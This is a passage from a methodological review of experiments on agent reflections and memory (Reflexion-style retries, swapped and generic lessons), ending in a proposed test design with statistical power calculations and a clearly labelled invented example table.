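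| Experiment | Where the text was used | Matched | Swapped | Generic | Irrelevant | Failure notice | Blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues | Retry | Yes | – | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| Stechly and colleagues | Retry | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Renze and Guven | Retry | Yes | – | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Weatherhead and colleagues | Retry | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
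| Jiang and colleagues | Retry | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Bai and colleagues | Retry | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* | Rest of the same task | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Nakayashiki | Next run of the same job | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| Chandra and colleagues | New puzzle layouts | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | New tasks | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – | – |
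| Liu and colleagues | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |

For agents that carry lessons to new tasks, "matched" means their ordinary memory. "Partly" marks an arm that comes close to the condition. For example, Nakayashiki's swapped lesson is about the same job but a different outcome.

As of October 2026, no published test of an ordinary Reflexion agent, with fixed weights, seems to include matched, swapped and generic reflections and a failure notice. Liu and colleagues used all four conditions, but only in training. Bai and colleagues tested Reflexion in its usual form, but their only control without a written memory was the blind retry.

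The experiments have conflicting results as well as different designs. Liu and colleagues found that swapping the reflections removed almost all of the gain, while Zhao and colleagues found that replacing lessons with symbols removed almost none. Four differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

### The same task or a new one

The experiments may disagree because lessons for new tasks leave out task-specific facts. If so, replacing the text should hurt performance more when the agent is still working on the task the text describes than when it has moved on to a new one.

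The agents in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* fit this prediction. Reinforcement learning had taught them to save notes to files, which they could reread after the software replaced the contents of their prompt. The paper copied each run at the first such replacement and continued it with its own notes, with blank notes, or with notes of the same length from another task in the same environment. Blank notes lowered success by an average of 14.1 percentage points and another task's notes by 11.5, and both lowered it in all four environments. However, these agents were continuing a task, not retrying a failed one, so their notes may have held facts and progress rather than a diagnosis.

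Staying on the same task isn't enough to make a memory's content matter, either. On three of the four problem sets used by Stechly and colleagues, accurate feedback helped GPT-4 no more than blind retries did. The prompts already contained every fact GPT-4 needed, so a memory's content may matter mainly when it supplies facts the agent can't easily get elsewhere.

*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* offers some support for this narrower explanation. The software deleted the early part of the transcript, so the agent had to look up any old facts it still needed. On a planning problem, lookups rose 2.5-fold with DeepSeek and threefold with GPT-5.5. In ALFWorld, where an agent can look around the room again, the same deletion caused no increase. The ALFWorld agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks with or without the deletion, so this is weak evidence.

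### Training or prompting

Liu and colleagues used the reflections only to grade answers during training. Swapping them might have a different effect on an agent that reads the text and then acts.

Liu and colleagues could have tested this, because they ran an ordinary Reflexion agent as a baseline. With three rounds of refinement, it scored 66.7% on AIME'24 and 58.4% on WebShop. But they only published swaps from training. In a separate check on 50 failed attempts, the model succeeded on 52–58% of its second attempts after reflecting, but without blind retries on the same problems, it's unclear how many of those successes were due to the reflections.

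A useless reflection might be fairly harmless in training because, if it barely changes the teacher's predictions, the rewards are close to zero and the student learns little from it. A retrying agent has no such filter, since it reads whatever is in its memory. This explanation doesn't always hold, because Shrestha and Tessier found that Qwen3-8B learned a great deal from solutions to unrelated problems.

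Swapping the notes in a prompt can also seriously hurt performance, as it did for the note-taking agents. But their training rewarded good use of the notes, which may be why the content mattered so much. Running the same swap before and after that training would show whether the training made the content matter more.

### True or false diagnoses

Nakayashiki created a case in which the matched reflection is worse than its replacement, whereas researchers running a swap experiment usually assume it is better.

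The model had to choose between two tools for a routine job, such as exporting data or sending invoices. In the log, the better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had used the better tool and failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, using ReasoningBank's instructions for learning from failures. A new session of the same model then read the log, a report of the earlier run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first.

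| Memory item | Reported outcome of the earlier run | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from the failure | Failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson from a success | Failure | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | Failure | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the failure | Success | 0.2% |

The figures are averages over 11 models and 256 invented jobs. The choice of tool had been sound, so the agent had no mistake to diagnose, and the matched lesson did worse than the swapped and irrelevant text. If false diagnoses can also harm a retrying agent, they would hide the benefit of accurate ones more than merely useless diagnoses would.

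The harm varied widely between models. Six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect, which reached 35 percentage points in one model. For the five Claude and GPT models, Nakayashiki ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. The effect averaged 4.2 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent and 18.1 points when it didn't. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed can be sensible, so some of these choices may not be errors.

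The 11.6% also depended on the instructions for writing the lesson. It fell to 7.5% when the model was asked to judge whether the decision had been sound, given what the agent knew at the time, and to 3.1% when a neutral instruction allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. Reflexion's prompt does not offer that option.

### Tasks that leave nothing to measure

A reflection can't change the result on a task the agent would solve anyway, or on one it can't solve even with help. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves a third of them, a reflection that adds 30 points on the remaining sixth raises the overall score by only 5 points.

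Zhao and colleagues scored their agents on all tasks, including any the agents could have solved without a memory, so a real effect of the lessons would have looked smaller than it was. Testing only on tasks the agent has already failed removes most of the easy ones, but many of those left may be too hard.

Bai and colleagues tried five schedules for showing reflections, from always to never. The agent solved 49 of the 58 ALFWorld tasks it had failed at first under at least one schedule, but only 18 of 64 HotPotQA questions. It failed the other 46 questions under every schedule, so they could not help show which schedule was better. Always and never showing reflections gave different results on only five HotPotQA questions, two solved only with reflections and three only without them.

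This explanation can account for small effects, but not for text that lowers the score. It also overlaps with the other three. For example, a lesson for a new task is less specific and more likely to be given when the agent needs no help. Separating the four explanations requires an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

### Irrelevant text is not a neutral baseline

An agent can score differently with irrelevant text than with no added text, and *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* measured how large the difference can be. Its agent had 24 turns to complete ten interdependent tasks. At the tenth turn, the software cut the transcript down to its most recent part and added a summary of up to 265 tokens.

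The summary held facts the agent could look up again, such as which task had to come first, and facts it could know only from its own history, such as how a task had failed. In the control, the experimenters replaced the first kind with facts about invented tasks and resources, keeping the format, position and length budget the same.

DeepSeek made an average of 20.4 lookups with the real summary and 31.9 with the made-up facts. The average with no summary was about 27, since 31.9 is 18% higher than that. The real facts therefore saved about 6.6 lookups and the made-up facts added about 4.9, which together account for the gap of 11.5. A researcher who treated the made-up summary as neutral would overstate the benefit of the real one by about three-quarters.

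The made-up facts did limited harm. The agent completed 81% of its tasks with the made-up facts and 75% with the real ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When the summary was limited to 100 tokens, the made-up facts had no detectable effect on the number of lookups. GPT-5.5 made 27.4 lookups with the made-up facts and 29.6 with no summary, so they did that model no net harm. The experimenters added this control after seeing their first results, but they fixed the criterion for judging it before running it.

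In other experiments, replacement text has sometimes done worse than no text and sometimes better. *REFLEX* needed 4.4 more calls on average to reach its target when the critic read the wrong evidence than when there was no critic. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, notes from another task scored 2.6 points higher than blank ones.

How closely the text seems to fit the task may matter. In *The Compliance Trap*, a memory from another task on the same website changed success by at most 3 points. Plausible but wrong advice about the current task lowered success by 20.8 points with Qwen3.5-27B and 14.9 with Gemini-3-Flash. These tasks were selected because memory changed their outcome in two Qwen models, so the drop would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of tasks.

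A test with a swapped arm therefore also needs a blind-retry arm. Suppose an agent solves 35 of 100 failed tasks with matched reflections and 24 with swapped ones. If it also solves 24 with blind retries, the matched reflections help. If it solves 35 with blind retries, the matched reflections add nothing, and the whole gap comes from harm done by the swapped ones.

### A full test on failed tasks

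The experimenters would first run the agent once on a large set of tasks and keep only those it failed. The agent would write one reflection on each failure, and the experimenters would leave these texts unchanged so that every arm used the same first attempts and the same reflections. Bai and colleagues already share the first trial between arms, but a full test should also restart the same task each time, which their MiniWoB trials do not do.

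For the swapped arm, the experimenters would shuffle the reflections so that each one went to exactly one other task. The matched and swapped arms would then contain the same set of texts, so differences in average length, tone or quality could not explain the result. Swapping reflections of similar length would also keep each prompt about as long as before. The shuffle should include only reflections on failures, so that each task still gets a reflection that reports a failure.

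Two kinds of swap would be useful. A swap within a family of tasks might give the mug task a reflection about examining a book with a lamp in another room. The advice to find the lamp first would still apply, but the location would be wrong. A swap between families might use a reflection about washing a knife, which would remove most of the shared advice as well. If the agent did better with swaps within a family than with swaps between families, the difference would estimate the value of advice that carries over to similar tasks.

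The other arms would be a generic reflection, irrelevant text, a failure notice and two separate runs of blind retry. The generic and irrelevant texts should match the reflections in length. Comparing the two blind-retry runs would show how many tasks change outcome by chance.

Answers need different treatment on different benchmarks. On a mathematics problem, the experimenters should remove the final answer and any intermediate result that gives it away. They could then show the redacted reflection, without the problem, to another model. If that model can still name the answer, the reflection leaks it. The location of a lamp is different, because the agent discovered it during its own attempt, and reflections are partly meant to preserve such discoveries. The matched arm should run both with and without the redaction.

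People should also grade each diagnosis against the log before any second attempt. The experimenters could then report the matched and swapped results separately for tasks with true and false diagnoses. In both arms, they should sort each task by the accuracy of the reflection originally written for it, so that each comparison covers the same tasks.

Every arm should have the same number of attempts, limit on actions, sampling settings and access to the old attempt. The main result should come from the second attempt, because an agent that keeps failing would write new reflections, which would soon differ between arms. The number of attempts can also change which arm scores higher. In the HotPotQA experiment by Bai and colleagues, reflection was one or two questions ahead of blind retry at the second, third and fourth trials, but one behind at the fifth.

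### Crossing the reflection with the verdict

Swapping reflections can weaken the failure signal as well as remove the diagnosis, so a crossed design varies the two separately. The experimenters would first remove phrases such as "I failed" from the reflections, leaving only the facts and the plan. They would then use a line above the text to state that the last attempt failed, state that it succeeded, or give no verdict.

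The table gives invented results for 100 failed tasks. The last row has no reflection, so it includes the failure notice and the blind retry.

| Text below the verdict | "Failed" | "Succeeded" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reflection | 35 | 22 | 28 |
| Swapped reflection | 24 | 19 | 23 |
| None | 25 | 18 | 22 |

When the agent isn't told whether it failed, it solves 5 more tasks with matched reflections than with swapped ones. When it is told that it failed, the advantage rises to 11, because the failure signal adds 7 solved tasks with matched reflections but only 1 with swapped ones. This difference of 6 is an interaction, meaning that the failure signal and matched reflections together add more than the sum of their separate effects.

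Dividing a gain into points for the signal and points for the diagnosis assumes that the two don't interact. Nakayashiki found a case in which nearly all of the effect came from the interaction. The failure report and the lesson from the failure each had almost no effect without the other, but together they led the agent to choose the worse tool 11.6% of the time.

That study is the nearest existing example of a crossed design, but it swapped lessons between two outcomes of the same job, not between tasks. It also measured a single choice and did not run the tool. In a retry experiment, an agent falsely told it succeeded has good reason to repeat the failed actions. The "succeeded" column therefore shows whether the agent uses the verdict, while the "no verdict" column is the better baseline for measuring the value of the failure signal.

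### Counting the tasks that only one arm solves

Because both arms attempt the same tasks, the comparison depends on the tasks that only one of them solves. In the invented experiment, the matched arm solves 35 tasks and the swapped arm solves 24. If 15 tasks are common to both, then only the matched arm solves 20, only the swapped arm solves 9, and neither solves the remaining 56.

If the two kinds of reflection were equally good, each of the 29 tasks on which the arms differ would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9, in either direction, is

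p = 2 × [C(29,0) + C(29,1) + … + C(29,9)] / 2²⁹ ≈ 0.06,

where C(29,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 29. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. An advantage of 11 points on 100 failed tasks thus falls just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The matched arm won 69% of the 29 tasks, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 85%.

The same test shows that some existing comparisons had little power to detect a difference. The 15-to-13 split that Bai and colleagues reported on ALFWorld gives a p-value of about 0.85. On HotPotQA, the arms differed on only five questions, so even a five-to-none split would have given a p-value of 0.06.

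The number of failed tasks needed for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 is approximately

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²,

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the two arms differ and *δ* is the difference in their success rates. With *d* = 0.29 and *δ* = 0.11, as in the example, *n* is about 186. The agent used by Bai and colleagues failed 58 of 134 ALFWorld tasks on its first trial. At that rate, the experimenters would need to start with about 430 tasks, more than three times as many as the benchmark set holds. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 900 failed tasks. An interaction needs roughly twice as many tasks as a simple difference of the same size, because it combines the chance variation of four arms instead of two.

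Repeating each arm several times on each task would reduce sampling noise, but ten attempts at one task are not equivalent to one attempt at each of ten tasks. The experimenters should average the repeats for each task, subtract the swapped average from the matched one, and treat each task's difference as a single observation. They can then randomly flip the signs of these differences thousands of times and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. Bai and colleagues take similar care with MiniWoB, calculating uncertainty from 64 task families rather than 640 individual cases.
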